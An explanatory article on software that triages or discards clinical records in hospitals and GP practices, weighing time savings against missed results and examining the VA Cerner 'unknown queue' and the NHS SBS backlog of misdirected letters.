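# Automated triage of clinical data in hospitals and the risks of removing human review

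## What does it mean for software to triage or discard clinical data?

Triaging clinical data means sorting incoming records by urgency or relevance to decide who looks at them and when. A record here is any single item in a clinical information system, such as a scan, a blood result, a letter, a patient's message, an order or an alert. Receptionists, secretaries and nurses used to do this sorting by hand, and software now does part of it. Much of that software only changes the order in which people look at records, but some hides records altogether.

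Software discards a clinical record if no one is due to look at it afterward, whether the software filed it, hid it, marked it as dealt with or deleted it. Most discarded records still exist, and a doctor may find one by chance months later. A relevant record is one that would have changed the patient's care if a competent person had read it in time. A miss is a relevant record that the software discarded.

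Clinical information can be missed even when no AI is involved. *Time saving or risky business?* (2019), published by the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, describes a general practitioner (GP) who referred a woman with dementia to a hospital. The hospital offered her three appointments, heard nothing and discharged her. It wrote to tell the practice, and staff filed the letter straight into her notes. Her condition got worse. The GP only learned that no specialist had seen her when a related acute problem came up some months later.

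### The path of one letter

When a hospital in England writes to a GP, a hospital doctor writes the letter or edits a draft that software has prepared. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that Chelsea and Westminster Hospitals have used a language model since August 2025 to pull diagnoses and test results from the record for discharge letters. Most letters are now sent electronically. Nottingham University Hospitals send GP letters digitally where they can, with an automatic fallback if the practice has not accessed the letter within seven days, according to NUH's *One million letters saved and improved patient experience*. The fallback covers letters that never arrive, but not those that a clerk opens and files.

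The letter arrives in the practice's document system, where someone matches it to the right patient and adds clinical codes. These are standard labels for diagnoses and procedures that let other software search the notes. ELFT's *GPSU scanning and coding SOP* (2023), the written procedure of an NHS trust in east London, requires staff to code discharge summaries, clinical letters, test results and imaging results. Someone then chooses who should read the letter. That person may or may not act on it, and the letter goes into the file.

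Many practices used to send every letter to the GP. AT Medics, a company with 26 surgeries in and around London, did this until it mapped the process and found that its GPs spent about an hour a day on letters, roughly 10% of which were duplicates. It then had administrative staff read the letters first. According to NHS England's *Document handling* (2017), this cut the number of letters reaching a GP by 71%.

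Software can draft the letter, match it, code it, shorten it, choose who reads it, or file it without anyone reading it. More than 2,500 GP practices use OneAdvanced's document system, and the company now sells tools that suggest codes and write summaries. Digital Health News' *AI agents in GP practices could save NHS £75m annually* reports that 143 practices are early adopters.

### A ladder of actions

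In roughly increasing order of severity, software can reorder the queue of records, route a record to a team, summarise it, suppress it, close or file it unread, or delete it.

Reordering is the mildest form of triage. In 2023, Southern California Permanente Medical Group introduced a tool that moves urgent patient messages to the top of the inbox. The median response time for those messages fell from 22 hours to five, and every message still gets an answer, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *22 hours to 5*. Routing changes who sees a record. MediRecords' Evolve Direct classifies incoming documents, matches each to a patient and a clinician, and puts unmatched ones in a holding area for staff to sort, according to IDM's *MediRecords targets inbox overload*. Someone still sees a misrouted record, though perhaps someone who cannot act on it.

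Summarising is harder to classify, because a person still looks, but at something shorter than the record. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a Stanford pilot in which hospital physicians gave safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. They noted omissions in 25% and invented content in 2%, and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. Those physicians were looking after the patients, so they could notice gaps that someone with only the summary could not. Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health's answer to EHR information overload* explains that Duke Health's summarising tool, Scout, links every claim to its source in the chart. The links make false statements easy to check, but they don't show readers what the summary omitted.

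The mildest way for software to discard a record is to suppress it. The record arrives but the software shows it to no one, as when an alert never reaches the screen or a result is hidden as a duplicate. Filing a record unread goes a little further, because the record then looks as if it has been dealt with. In *Filter the letters sent to GPs*, Voase and Milligan describe a scheme they began in 2015, in which two GPs in East Yorkshire had their secretaries mark each letter "doctor action", "doctor aware" or "file". About 70% went straight to file. A practice that files letters wrongly can still go back through its files to find them. Deletion is the most extreme form of discard because it removes that evidence too.

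The main difference among these actions is whether someone still reads the message. If software wrongly puts a message at the bottom of the inbox, the clinician who reads it at the end of the day sees the error, treats the patient and can report the fault. A wrongly discarded message may never be read, and staff won't find the error in their ordinary work. They tend to discover it when the patient returns sicker.

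Delays can harm patients. Permanente's Khang Nguyen gave Becker's the example of a patient who writes that he cannot move his arm and does not know how short the window for treatment is. Reordering is safe only where staff finish the queue, because anything they never reach is effectively discarded.

### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. Northgate Medical Centre in Chester wrote such rules for its staff, and a program could follow most of them. Normal test results, missed-appointment letters and routine clinic letters that need no action do not go to a GP. Safeguarding letters and discharge letters after emergency admissions do. Medication changes go to the medicines manager, who acts on them and then forwards them to a GP for sign-off. GPs there now receive 22% of the post, according to NHS England's *78% reduction in correspondence going to GPs*. England's care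 regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), separates rule-based automation from AI because rules give the same outcome for the same input every time. This makes rules easy to inspect, but it also means that any mistake in them recurs. The letter about the woman with dementia was a missed-appointment letter, so a program applying Northgate's rule would file it, and every letter like it, unread.

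Rules also depend on the habits of the people who fill in the form. Hospital letters in parts of the NHS have a box headed "Actions for GP", and a rule could file any letter where the box is empty or contains "none". In *Action required*, a GP's account of that box, Miller (2026) recalls that it worked much as intended at first, and regrets not having thought harder about the effects of making it compulsory. If people can't move on until they fill in the box, they will type something even when the GP has nothing to do.

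A trained classifier learns from many past records with known answers instead of following hand-written rules like these. It gives each new record a score, such as how likely a chest X-ray is to be abnormal. Someone then sets a cut-off, and the system discards whatever scores below it. Permanente's message tool is a classifier used only for sorting. Its designers accepted extra false alarms on the urgent labels because a delayed message about shortness of breath is worse than an unnecessary check, as they explain in the study summarised by TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*.

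Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, take in and return free text. One model can summarise a letter, suggest codes and judge urgency without separate training for each job. Mayo Clinic has built such a tool for referrals that used to arrive by fax, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic triages patient referrals with AI*. The tool draws information from several documents, writes a summary and flags urgent cases, and staff check it for accuracy. But a model's output can vary where a rule's would not, and a fluent summary can contain things that were never in the letter.

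An agent is a language model with tools. It queries the record system, chooses a next step, and can also change the system by placing an order, sending a message or creating a referral. Suppliers use the word more loosely. OneAdvanced's "agents", for example, suggest codes and summaries to staff. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 tasks adapted from real specialist consultations, using the standard interfaces of commercial record systems. A task took 27 tool calls on average. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, and 28% when success meant getting the task right in all three attempts.

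Consistency matters if an agent may file clinical data. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the resulting orders. At a setting that allows some randomness, an eight-billion-parameter model placed orders in 43 of the tasks. The set of orders differed between runs in all 43, and in 26 the model ordered something on some runs and nothing on others. A smaller model at a near-deterministic setting was much more consistent. Its orders differed in 3 of 20 tasks, and it never switched between ordering something and ordering nothing on the same task. Both were small open models that a hospital could run on its own machines, and Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that the problem exists, not that these rates hold elsewhere. An agent that forwards a letter on one run and files it on the next would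 be hard to audit, because re-running the case might not reproduce the mistake.

Hospitals have mostly kept agents away from such decisions. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents* (February 2026), executives described largely administrative uses, and Mass General Brigham's digital chief said the health system had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. But Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, has a platform on which hospitals can build agents that act inside the record. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that early adopters have the platform now and that it will be widely available in 2027.

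### Counting what gets lost

Suppose 1,000 records arrive, 50 of them relevant, and a system sorts them like this:

| | Kept for a person | Discarded | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all incoming records that are relevant: 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of relevant records that the system keeps for a person to read, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it discards, 760 of 950, or 80%. The elusion rate is the share of discarded records that were relevant: 5 of 765, about 0.65%. (Medical papers more often give its complement, the negative predictive value, here 99.35%.)

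The staff now read 235 records instead of 1,000, but the software has discarded five relevant ones. People use "miss rate" for the share of misses among the relevant records (10%), the discarded records (0.65%), or all incoming records (0.5%).

The gap can be far wider in real data. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It includes a study by AlJasmi and colleagues of 1.3 million X-rays from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates. Vasilev and colleagues calculated from the published accuracy that the software classed 749 abnormal films as normal. That is 3.8% of the abnormal films, 0.08% of the films it classed as normal and 0.06% of all films. The highest percentage is more than sixty times the lowest, though all three describe the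 same 749 films. "Abnormal" is also only an approximation of "relevant", since some abnormalities would not change a patient's treatment.

Low prevalence produces the spread, and prevalence may be very low in clinical mail. *The impact of delayed paper communication to primary care from secondary care* followed up 249 letters that reached GPs 18 to 24 months late and found no documented harm from the delay. Most were brief summaries of routine visits, and in the more serious cases the hospital had also used another channel, such as email. The sample is small, so even if one late letter in a hundred caused harm, a batch of 249 would show none about one time in twelve.

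### Who still reads

Human review means that a person with the relevant training looks at the record itself before the decision about it is final. Sorting systems allow for this in three ways.

A person may read every record with the software's help. Chiddingfold Surgery in England tells its patients in *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* (2026) that software suggests codes from hospital letters, that trained staff review each one, and that the AI makes no autonomous clinical decisions. Or a person may read only what the system passes on, which is how Northgate's GPs work and how software that clears normal X-rays would work. Safety then depends on whether the system discards the right records. In the arrangement with the least human review, the system handles every record itself and a person only audits samples afterwards.

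Practices often combine selective reading with audits. AT Medics checks random selections of its letters, and the East Yorkshire GPs receive every letter for one week in every six months. Because an audit happens after letters are discarded, it is not human review, but it can find misses and sometimes allow staff to correct them. An audit also needs to report how many letters were checked so that the miss rate can be calculated. AT Medics' audit of six months of letters found one that should have gone to a GP but had not, with no harm to the patient, but NHS England does not give the number checked.

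What a reviewer looks at and checks for matters as much as whether there is a reviewer. Someone who validates the codes on a letter may never consider whether a GP should act on it. CQC guidance allows non-clinical staff to review normal test results with suitable safeguards, but says that anyone reviewing results should have access to the medical record and training in what the results mean. Even when a person has to read everything, errors they catch can still end up in the record. A healthy London man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening because an AI-written summary in his notes wrongly listed diabetes and probable heart disease. The summary dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, and it placed the hospital in "Health City". Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that, according to an NHS representative,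 a member of staff had spotted and corrected the errors but was distracted and saved the original version.

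## Why do hospitals want to take people out of the review?

Reading every record takes staff time, and in radiology the work is growing faster than the staff. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which had a reply from the head of every NHS radiology department in the UK, reports that imaging in England grew by 5.9% between the financial years 2023/24 and 2024/25. Complex scans such as CT and MRI, which radiologists nearly always report themselves, grew by 9%, while the number of consultant radiologists in the UK rose by 4.3%. The College estimates that the UK is short of 2,313 full-time consultants, 32% of the number it needs. The College is the radiologists' professional body and campaigns for more posts, but the imaging counts come from NHS England.

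General practice has a similar problem, as AT Medics found with its letters. Changes to the GP contract in 2025/26 also increased demand for online access, according to OneAdvanced's *What you need to know about artificial intelligence in primary care*, though OneAdvanced sells software for handling that demand.

### Most reading finds nothing

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend nearly all their screening time on normal images. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of using software to take normal images away from the radiologist. They used 114,229 mammograms from one Californian centre, including 864 (0.76%) from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. They scored the images with Mirai, an open-source model, and asked what would have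 happened if no radiologist had read the lowest-scoring ones.

At the more cautious of the two main cut-offs, the software would have removed 41,127 mammograms, or 36% of the total. Radiologists had caught 30 cancers in that group, or one for about every 1,370 mammograms they read, compared with one for every 107 among the mammograms the software would have kept. At an illustrative pace of one minute per mammogram, they would have spent almost 23 hours reading for each cancer caught in the low-scoring group and less than two hours for each one in the rest.

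The efficiency argument is strongest here, because radiologists are scarce and those 23 hours could go to patients who are far more likely to be ill. But the argument depends on the hospital using the hours that way, because otherwise it saves money and misses 30 cancers that it used to find.

### Why help is not enough

If hospitals use software to speed up the reading but keep a radiologist to review every record, the radiologist still has to open each one, check the patient's history, compare the software's answer with the image and sign the report. Advocates of removing the reviewer argue that much of the cost lies in those steps.

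Samir Abboud, chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, says in an account published by Mint that he used to finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds. Since Northwestern introduced software that drafts the reports, he takes about 45 seconds to check one.

Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 films a year and those times hold for all of them. The drafts save 30 seconds a film, or about 833 hours a year, but radiologists still spend 1,250 hours checking. If the software calls 20% of the films normal and the hospital stops reading those, it saves another 45 seconds on each of 20,000 films, or 250 hours. According to the College, a full-time consultant is contracted for about 42 hours a week and spends 48% of that time reporting, so 250 hours is about twelve weeks of one consultant's reporting.

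The result depends heavily on the two times. Abboud's 75 seconds was his fastest, and both numbers are his own estimates. Northwestern also measured the effect across its radiologists, in a study that Abboud co-wrote. That study, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), compared 11,980 films reported with a draft against the same number that the same radiologists had reported before they had the software. The average time fell from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, a reduction of 15.5%. Times did not change in a comparison group of radiologists who did not use the drafts. The study was not randomised, and the reduction of 29.4 seconds has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds either way.

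Other radiologists work much faster. A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 seconds to 13.3. The time fell from 13.1 seconds to 10.8 for films that the AI marked as normal and did not change for films with findings.

Here is the same example with each set of times:

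| Source of the times | Seconds per film, before and after | Hours saved by assistance | Further hours saved by not reading 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abboud's estimate, in Mint | 75 to 45 | 833 | 250 |
| Huang and colleagues | 189.2 to 159.8 | 817 | 888 |
| Chest X-ray study in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* | 14.8 to 13.3 | 42 | 60 |

The last row uses the 10.8 seconds that radiologists spent on normal films. The first two rows use the average for all films, which probably overstates the saving, because normal films take less time. If normal films took the same fraction of the average time as in the chest X-ray study, the 250 hours would fall to about 200 and the 888 to about 720. The studies also timed different tasks: documenting a film in Huang and colleagues' study, and reading it in the chest X-ray study.

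Removing the reviewer saves more time than assisting them if the share of films cleared, multiplied by the time it takes to check one, is greater than the time assistance saves per film. On Abboud's figures, clearing 20% of films at 45 seconds each saves an average of 9 seconds per film, well below the 30 seconds he gains from a draft. On Northwestern's averages, clearing 20% at 159.8 seconds each saves 32 seconds per film, slightly more than the 29.4 seconds gained from assistance. The case for removing people is therefore stronger when checking is slow, as it will be if radiologists check properly.

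Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI laboratory at Harvard, argues that accuracy is also a reason to divide the work between AI and clinicians. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises his talk. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists, his team found that an AI model beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but showing radiologists the model's answers did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave those answers too little weight. He proposes that AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. If he is right, a hospital that has a person check every film may pay for the checking without getting better readings. That depends on how well people catch the software's errors and whether the software's confidence is justified.

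### Delay also harms patients

Hospitals that require human review can harm patients by making them wait. In 2024/25 more than a million NHS imaging studies missed the 28-day target for a report, and nearly half of those were complex scans. The Royal College of Radiologists found that 79% of heads of department knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages. One described late reports that showed new cancers and cancers that had progressed. These answers show that such harm is widespread among departments, but not how many patients it affects.

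Reordering the queue solves part of this problem. Northwestern's software also checked for unexpected collapsed lungs, in a trial that ran without alerting anyone. It flagged scans a median of 24 seconds after they were taken, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the clinical team. In one case, a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung and the emergency department sent the patient home. The hospital had to call the patient back six hours later. Moving that film to the top of the list could have prevented the delay, and a person would still have read every film.

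Reordering the list does not reduce the total work, however, and if a department falls further behind each month, patients at the bottom will wait longer and longer. Removing normal films does shorten the list, but these are some of the quickest films to read, and a CT scan can take a radiologist far longer than a plain X-ray. The 250 hours in the example would clear only a small part of a backlog of complex scans.

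A shorter list might also make radiologists more accurate, because tired readers miss things. Bernstein and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists may do better when they read fewer cases and when more of those cases are abnormal. At the cautious cut-off, the mammograms left for radiologists included 129 cancers that they had originally missed. They would need to catch 23% of these cancers to make up for the 30 lost in the discarded group. Bernstein and colleagues used a catch rate of 30% as an illustration and say the true rate is unknown. Removing the low-scoring mammograms would also have spared 2,444 women without cancer a recall for further tests.

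But if a hospital fills the radiologists' freed time with other scans, the backlog shrinks and they end the day as tired as before. If it lets them read fewer scans instead, they may read better, but the backlog stays.

### Do the promised savings appear?

OneAdvanced claims that its tools for coding and summarising GP letters could save the NHS £75 million a year and free up the equivalent of 150,000 appointments a week. To get the £75 million, it valued the time saved in 143 early-adopter practices at an average of £12,000 a practice and multiplied that by all 6,277 practices in England. The early adopters are 2% of the total, and practices that volunteer for new software may benefit more from it than the rest would.

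The 150,000 appointments were also calculated from time saved, at about 24 a week for each practice, rather than counted from extra patients seen. In focus groups described in the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, GPs said they mainly used the time AI saved them to rest and cut their overtime. That may keep some of them in the job, but it would not produce the extra appointments.

NHS England makes a similar claim for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which it is giving to 505,000 staff after a pilot in which it reported a saving of 43 minutes per person per day. No one has independently verified that figure and NHS England has not published its method, according to The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. If all 505,000 saved 43 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the total would equal about 48,000 full-time posts. NHS England expects to free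 the equivalent of about 3,600 posts for patient care. It therefore seems to assume that most of the reported saving will not go to patient care.

Studies that time particular tasks do find savings. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience reported 30 cases in 27.9 minutes with AI and 42.9 without it, a cut of 35%. The systematic review includes a study in which draft reports cut the reading time for a chest X-ray from 34.2 seconds to 19.8, though that study's corresponding author worked for the developer. Northwestern's figure of 15.5% is smaller, but it comes from thousands of X-rays in ordinary clinical work, so it is the better guide to how much time a hospital might save.

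Cutting the time spent on all reporting by 15.5% would free about 7% of a British consultant's week, because reporting takes up about half of it. If imaging kept growing at 5.9% a year and staffing did not change, the extra work would use up that saving in about three years.

Heads of radiology departments mostly report that AI has saved no work. Three-quarters of UK departments now use AI in some form, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Among those, 13% said it had reduced their workload and 15% said it had increased it. Report drafting had the best results, with 24% of the departments using it reporting less work. One radiologist told the College that AI slows down reporting of acute strokes, because it is often wrong and the radiologist then has to explain why in the report. These are managers' impressions over twelve months, and some of the tools were new, so later results may be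 better.

*Beyond productivity* (Mahboob, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by NHS England's London region, reached a similar view of administrative AI. Drawing on a literature review and two discussions with staff, it concluded that AI moves work into checking, correcting and handling exceptions, and that evidence of large productivity gains is limited. One participant pointed out that the software may write a letter faster, but the clinician still has to check it for errors. After a few weeks, Mount Sinai in New York paused a tool that drafted replies to patients' messages, because doctors found the drafts needed too much rewriting. Epic, which makes the tool, says it has saved nurses up to 30 seconds per exchange.

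Supporters of human review could cite these results as a reason to distrust any promised saving, while opponents could reply that checking uses up the time saved. Both arguments have some merit, but the studies timed people working with software, so the hours saved by removing those people have only been calculated so far.

Hospitals also have other ways to close the gap. Among departments that had tried each remedy, 70% said changing the mix of staff or adding administrative support had raised productivity, while 28% said the same of AI. Hospitals could also request fewer scans. The number of CT scans ordered from emergency departments in England doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24 while attendances per head stayed stable, and the College believes that many scans do not help the patient.

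### The costs that the sums leave out

The 250 hours are a gross saving, because a hospital that stops reading normal films must still audit a sample to check the software's accuracy. Checking 5% of the 20,000 cleared films at 75 seconds each would take about 21 hours a year. This uses the slower reading time because the auditor should work without the software's draft. Radiologists would also spend time on second readings of disputed films, monitoring the software and dealing with its supplier.

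Outsourcing gives some idea of how this work can return to hospital staff. British hospitals pay outside companies to report many of their scans, and 90% of heads of department worry about the extra work this creates for their own staff, such as double-checking the reports.

When the software raises a false alarm, it keeps a normal film for review. The film takes no longer to read than before, but the reader knows that the software kept it and may be more inclined to order further tests. Radiologists had recalled 6,732 women without cancer from the mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues' cautious cut-off would have kept. A 36% rise in such recalls would cancel out the 2,444 that the software would have avoided.

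The largest omitted cost is probably the look-back review, a retrospective check of discarded records to find patients who were harmed or are still at risk. If the hospital discovered after a year that its software had been clearing films it should have kept, radiologists would have to reread all 20,000, and they could hardly rely on the same software. At 75 seconds a film, rereading them would take about 417 hours and cancel out twenty months of savings. Contacting patients and repeating scans would take more time still.

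## What happens to patients when a record reaches nobody?

Two large losses of clinical records show what can happen to patients when nobody reads a record. In American veterans' hospitals, software sent doctors' orders to a list that staff did not know about. In England, office workers put misdirected letters between GPs into boxes and left them there. Neither case involved AI, but both are useful here because clinicians later checked the affected records one by one for harm to the patient.

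### The unknown queue

In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) switched on a new electronic record system, made by Cerner (now part of Oracle), at its Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Spokane, Washington. By June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for care. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), a report by the VA Office of Inspector General, explains how this happened.

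A doctor who ordered a follow-up appointment, for example, had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The software could deliver each type of order only to certain locations, but the list showed every location at the hospital. If the doctor picked one that could not receive the order, the system still accepted the signature and showed the order as placed. It then put the order in the "unknown queue", which Cerner had designed to catch orders the software could not deliver. The clinic that should have booked the patient received nothing, and the doctor got no alert. The VA's old record system would have warned the doctor and refused the signature.

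Hospital staff could not see the queue, an arrangement one VA leader compared to a post office stuffing undeliverable mail behind a bush. Until March 2022, staff relied on a Cerner employee to send them a report listing the queue's orders, and then had to cancel and re-enter each one by hand.

Patients noticed the problem first. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported lost orders because patients had been asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's staff investigated the next day and found more than 2,000 lost orders. But Cerner did not remove the unmatched locations from the list until September 2021, and it added an alert for doctors only in February 2022.

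In June 2021, VA clinicians began checking whether the delays had harmed anyone. They assessed 1,286 orders and found 149 adverse events. They classed two as major, meaning the patient permanently lost some bodily function, was disfigured, or needed surgery or inpatient care. Another 52 were moderate, meaning a longer hospital stay or a higher level of care. The other 95 were minor, with no injury and no extra care.

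One of the major cases involved a homeless veteran in his sixties with a history of depression, who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. His psychiatrist restarted his antidepressants and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody booked the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, he called the Veterans Crisis Line from a park and said he had a plan to kill himself. An ambulance took him to a local hospital, which admitted him to its mental health unit. Nobody can know whether an appointment two weeks earlier would have prevented the crisis, but it would have given a psychiatrist a chance to notice he was getting worse.

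In one moderate case, a patient with swollen legs needed a fitting for compression stockings. The order disappeared in December 2020, and in May 2021 the patient went to urgent care with worse swelling.

Some of the delays classed as minor were worrying. In March 2021, a doctor referred a patient with uncontrolled diabetes for education and treatment, but the patient didn't get an appointment until 14 months later, after a second order. By then a new doctor had diagnosed chronic kidney disease caused by the diabetes. Diabetic kidney disease usually takes years to develop, so the lost order may not have caused it. But the "minor" rating was based on the extra care that reviewers could attribute to the delay, so it is a poor measure of the patient's health.

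Clinicians spent more than 450 hours on the review's two rounds of assessment, or about 21 minutes per order. A hospital leader estimated that local staff spent another 597 hours completing the work.

### The dispute over cause and repair

The VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, accepted the inspectors' two recommendations but rejected much of their account. He described the queue as a failsafe and said orders go unfulfilled mainly because of human error, such as mistakes in data entry. He also said the VA and Cerner had both failed to check the queue. The inspectors replied that the system had offered doctors invalid locations for their orders and then confirmed those orders. They agreed with him that the queue worked as Cerner had designed it, so testing only for faults in the code would not have found the danger.

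The two sides also disagreed about what the VA had known. Cerner produced a document to show that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and their supervisor both told the inspectors they had not heard of the queue before the launch. Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with the queue on a help forum since 2014.

Remy also disputed the number of lost orders. He said the 8,531 radiology orders, mostly for X-rays, came from walk-in patients and should not count as unfilled, which would leave 2,512. The inspectors counted them because radiology staff had to deal with each one to make sure the patient got the right care.

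In June 2022 VA officials told the inspectors that the repair was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had counted 522 that morning. The two numbers may be compatible, because Remy's written reply gave 28 as the May average for Mann-Grandstaff alone, while the inspectors had counted orders at six medical centres. If both were right, Mann-Grandstaff, which had learned to check its queue, was keeping it short, and most of the 522 orders were at other centres. The following month Case (2022), in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, told Congress that Oracle Cerner's leaders had confirmed that the software needed further updates.

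Hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest did not want the VA to abolish the queue. According to Remy, they found it useful once they knew how to work with it. A list of undeliverable orders makes patients safer if someone checks it every day, but nobody at the Spokane hospital had known the list existed.

### "Just filing"

NHS Shared Business Services (NHS SBS), in which the Department of Health owned just under half the shares, had contracts to forward misdirected medical post in three regions of England. If a hospital wrote to a patient's former GP, the practice could send the letter to NHS SBS, which was supposed to find the new GP and pass it on. The post included test results, changes to medication and child protection notes. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes what happened to the post.

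NHS SBS inherited 8,146 unprocessed items when it took over the work in the East Midlands in 2011. The backlog reached about 205,000 items across the three regions by January 2014 and 435,000 by March 2016. Searches of the company's archives then brought the total to about 709,000.

Managers knew about the backlog for most of that time. Monthly reports mentioned it in 2011 and 2012. An internal review in January 2014 warned that patients were at risk because their GPs did not have the letters, but the company made no plan to deal with this. It kept the files in a room labelled "clinical notes" until a manager took the label down because "you don't want to advertise what's in that room". The company told the auditors that leaving the door unlabelled helped keep the documents secure.

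In the summer of 2015 an administrator sent three emails to senior staff about the boxes of unprocessed letters. Colleagues had told him they would process the letters when they had staff to spare. That September the company entered the backlog on its risk register, but only as a cost, estimated at £45,000. It told NHS England about the backlog in March 2016.

The chief executive told his board that staff had considered the work "just filing". The contracts encouraged that view by setting targets for registering patients and paying GPs but none for forwarding post. Forwarding earned the company about £193,000 a year out of revenues of £87 million. To protect patients' privacy, managers had also told some staff to read only enough of a letter to find the right address, so those staff could easily handle an urgent test result without knowing it.

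Some of the post may no longer exist. In August 2015 the administrator reported that colleagues had begun destroying documents from the backlog. A manager investigated, found that staff had destroyed 35 sacks of records, and concluded that this followed an NHS policy allowing destruction ten years after a patient's death. But the sacks held correspondence from 2011 and 2012, which the policy does not seem to cover, and some of it was about patients whom staff could not trace. The auditors could not establish whether the sacks came from the backlog, and nobody had recorded which patients the documents concerned.

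NHS England's child safeguarding lead read 237 of the child protection notes in March 2016 and found that 56 were high priority. In one case, staff had to trace the child immediately and alert the local safeguarding team.

NHS England estimated that the incident cost at least £6.6 million in administration, including £2.5 million paid to GPs for checking letters. The total is about 34 times what the company earned in a year from forwarding the post.

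### What the harm review found

Clinicians sorted the NHS SBS backlog before GPs checked it. They classed 2,508 items as high priority and about 535,000 as low priority. Most of the other 170,000 or so were routine administration, forms for temporary patients or papers about people who had died. NHS England asked GPs to compare each letter with the patient's notes and say whether the delay might have caused harm.

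By the end of May 2017, GPs had reviewed about 360,000 documents. NHS England had 1,788 cases of potential harm to investigate further and had confirmed no actual harm. The potential harm category also included patients who had since died, whatever the cause. The 1,788 cases included 333 deaths, and the auditors reported no evidence connecting any of them with the backlog.

The sorting picked out the riskier letters. Among the items GPs had assessed, 9.6% of the high-priority ones were potential harm cases, compared with 0.36% of the low-priority ones. But there were so many low-priority letters that they accounted for 1,295 cases of potential harm, against 229 from the high-priority group. If NHS England had checked only the high-priority letters, it would have missed most of the cases it later decided to investigate.

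In November 2017 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that GPs had still not reviewed 102,000 letters, although NHS England had paid them in advance. NHS England wrote to those GPs that it was assuming they had finished their reviews and found no harm, according to The Register's *NHS England told to get a grip on patient records after £6.6m blunder* (2017). The committee objected that NHS England had assumed this "without evidence", according to Civil Service World's *PAC censures Department of Health after 'staggering mishandling of data'*. By June 2018 NHS England was planning to reclaim about £260,000 from practices that it claimed had not done the reviews, Pulse reported.

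The harm review repeated the original mistake of not confirming that a person had read the letters. When GPs didn't reply, NHS England assumed they had found no harm. If GPs had found potential harm in the 102,000 letters that got no reply as often as in the low-priority letters they did check, they would have flagged about 370 more cases.

NHS England's chief executive, Simon Stevens, told MPs in October 2017 that there was no evidence of clinical harm to any patient, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. But in June 2018 the committee reported two cases in which specialists could not rule out harm, and nearly 2,000 that NHS England was still assessing, according to Digital Health's *NHS England heavily criticised for misdirected clinical correspondence* (2018). The committee's report also covered a second backlog, so these figures cannot be attributed to the NHS SBS letters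 alone. They are also interim and do not show whether anyone eventually confirmed harm. The last paper listed in UK Parliament's *NHS Correspondence handling inquiry* (2018) is a letter from NHS England dated January 2019.

### Why nobody noticed

In both cases the sender had good reason to think the record had arrived. The psychiatrist in Spokane had signed an order, and the screen showed it as placed. A GP practice had received a test result for someone who was not its patient and had posted it to the office responsible for forwarding it.

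The people who should have received these records will not chase them, because they did not know to expect them. A booking clerk does not know that a psychiatrist wants to see a patient in four weeks until the order arrives, and a new GP does not know that a hospital has written to the patient's previous GP.

The usual performance measures did not reveal the problem, because they covered only work that staff received or that counted towards contract targets. A clinic could book every order on its list within a day and look excellent while thousands of other orders sat in the unknown queue. NHS SBS could meet all its targets without forwarding any letters.

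The patient may then be the only person who knows that something is missing. In Spokane, people who had been promised a scan asked where it was. Patients who are very ill or confused, or who never knew that a doctor had ordered a test, are less likely to ask. The English patients had little chance to ask because the Department of Health decided in April 2016 not to tell the public yet. The department did not know how many people were at risk and wanted to avoid unnecessary worry. It informed Parliament that July.

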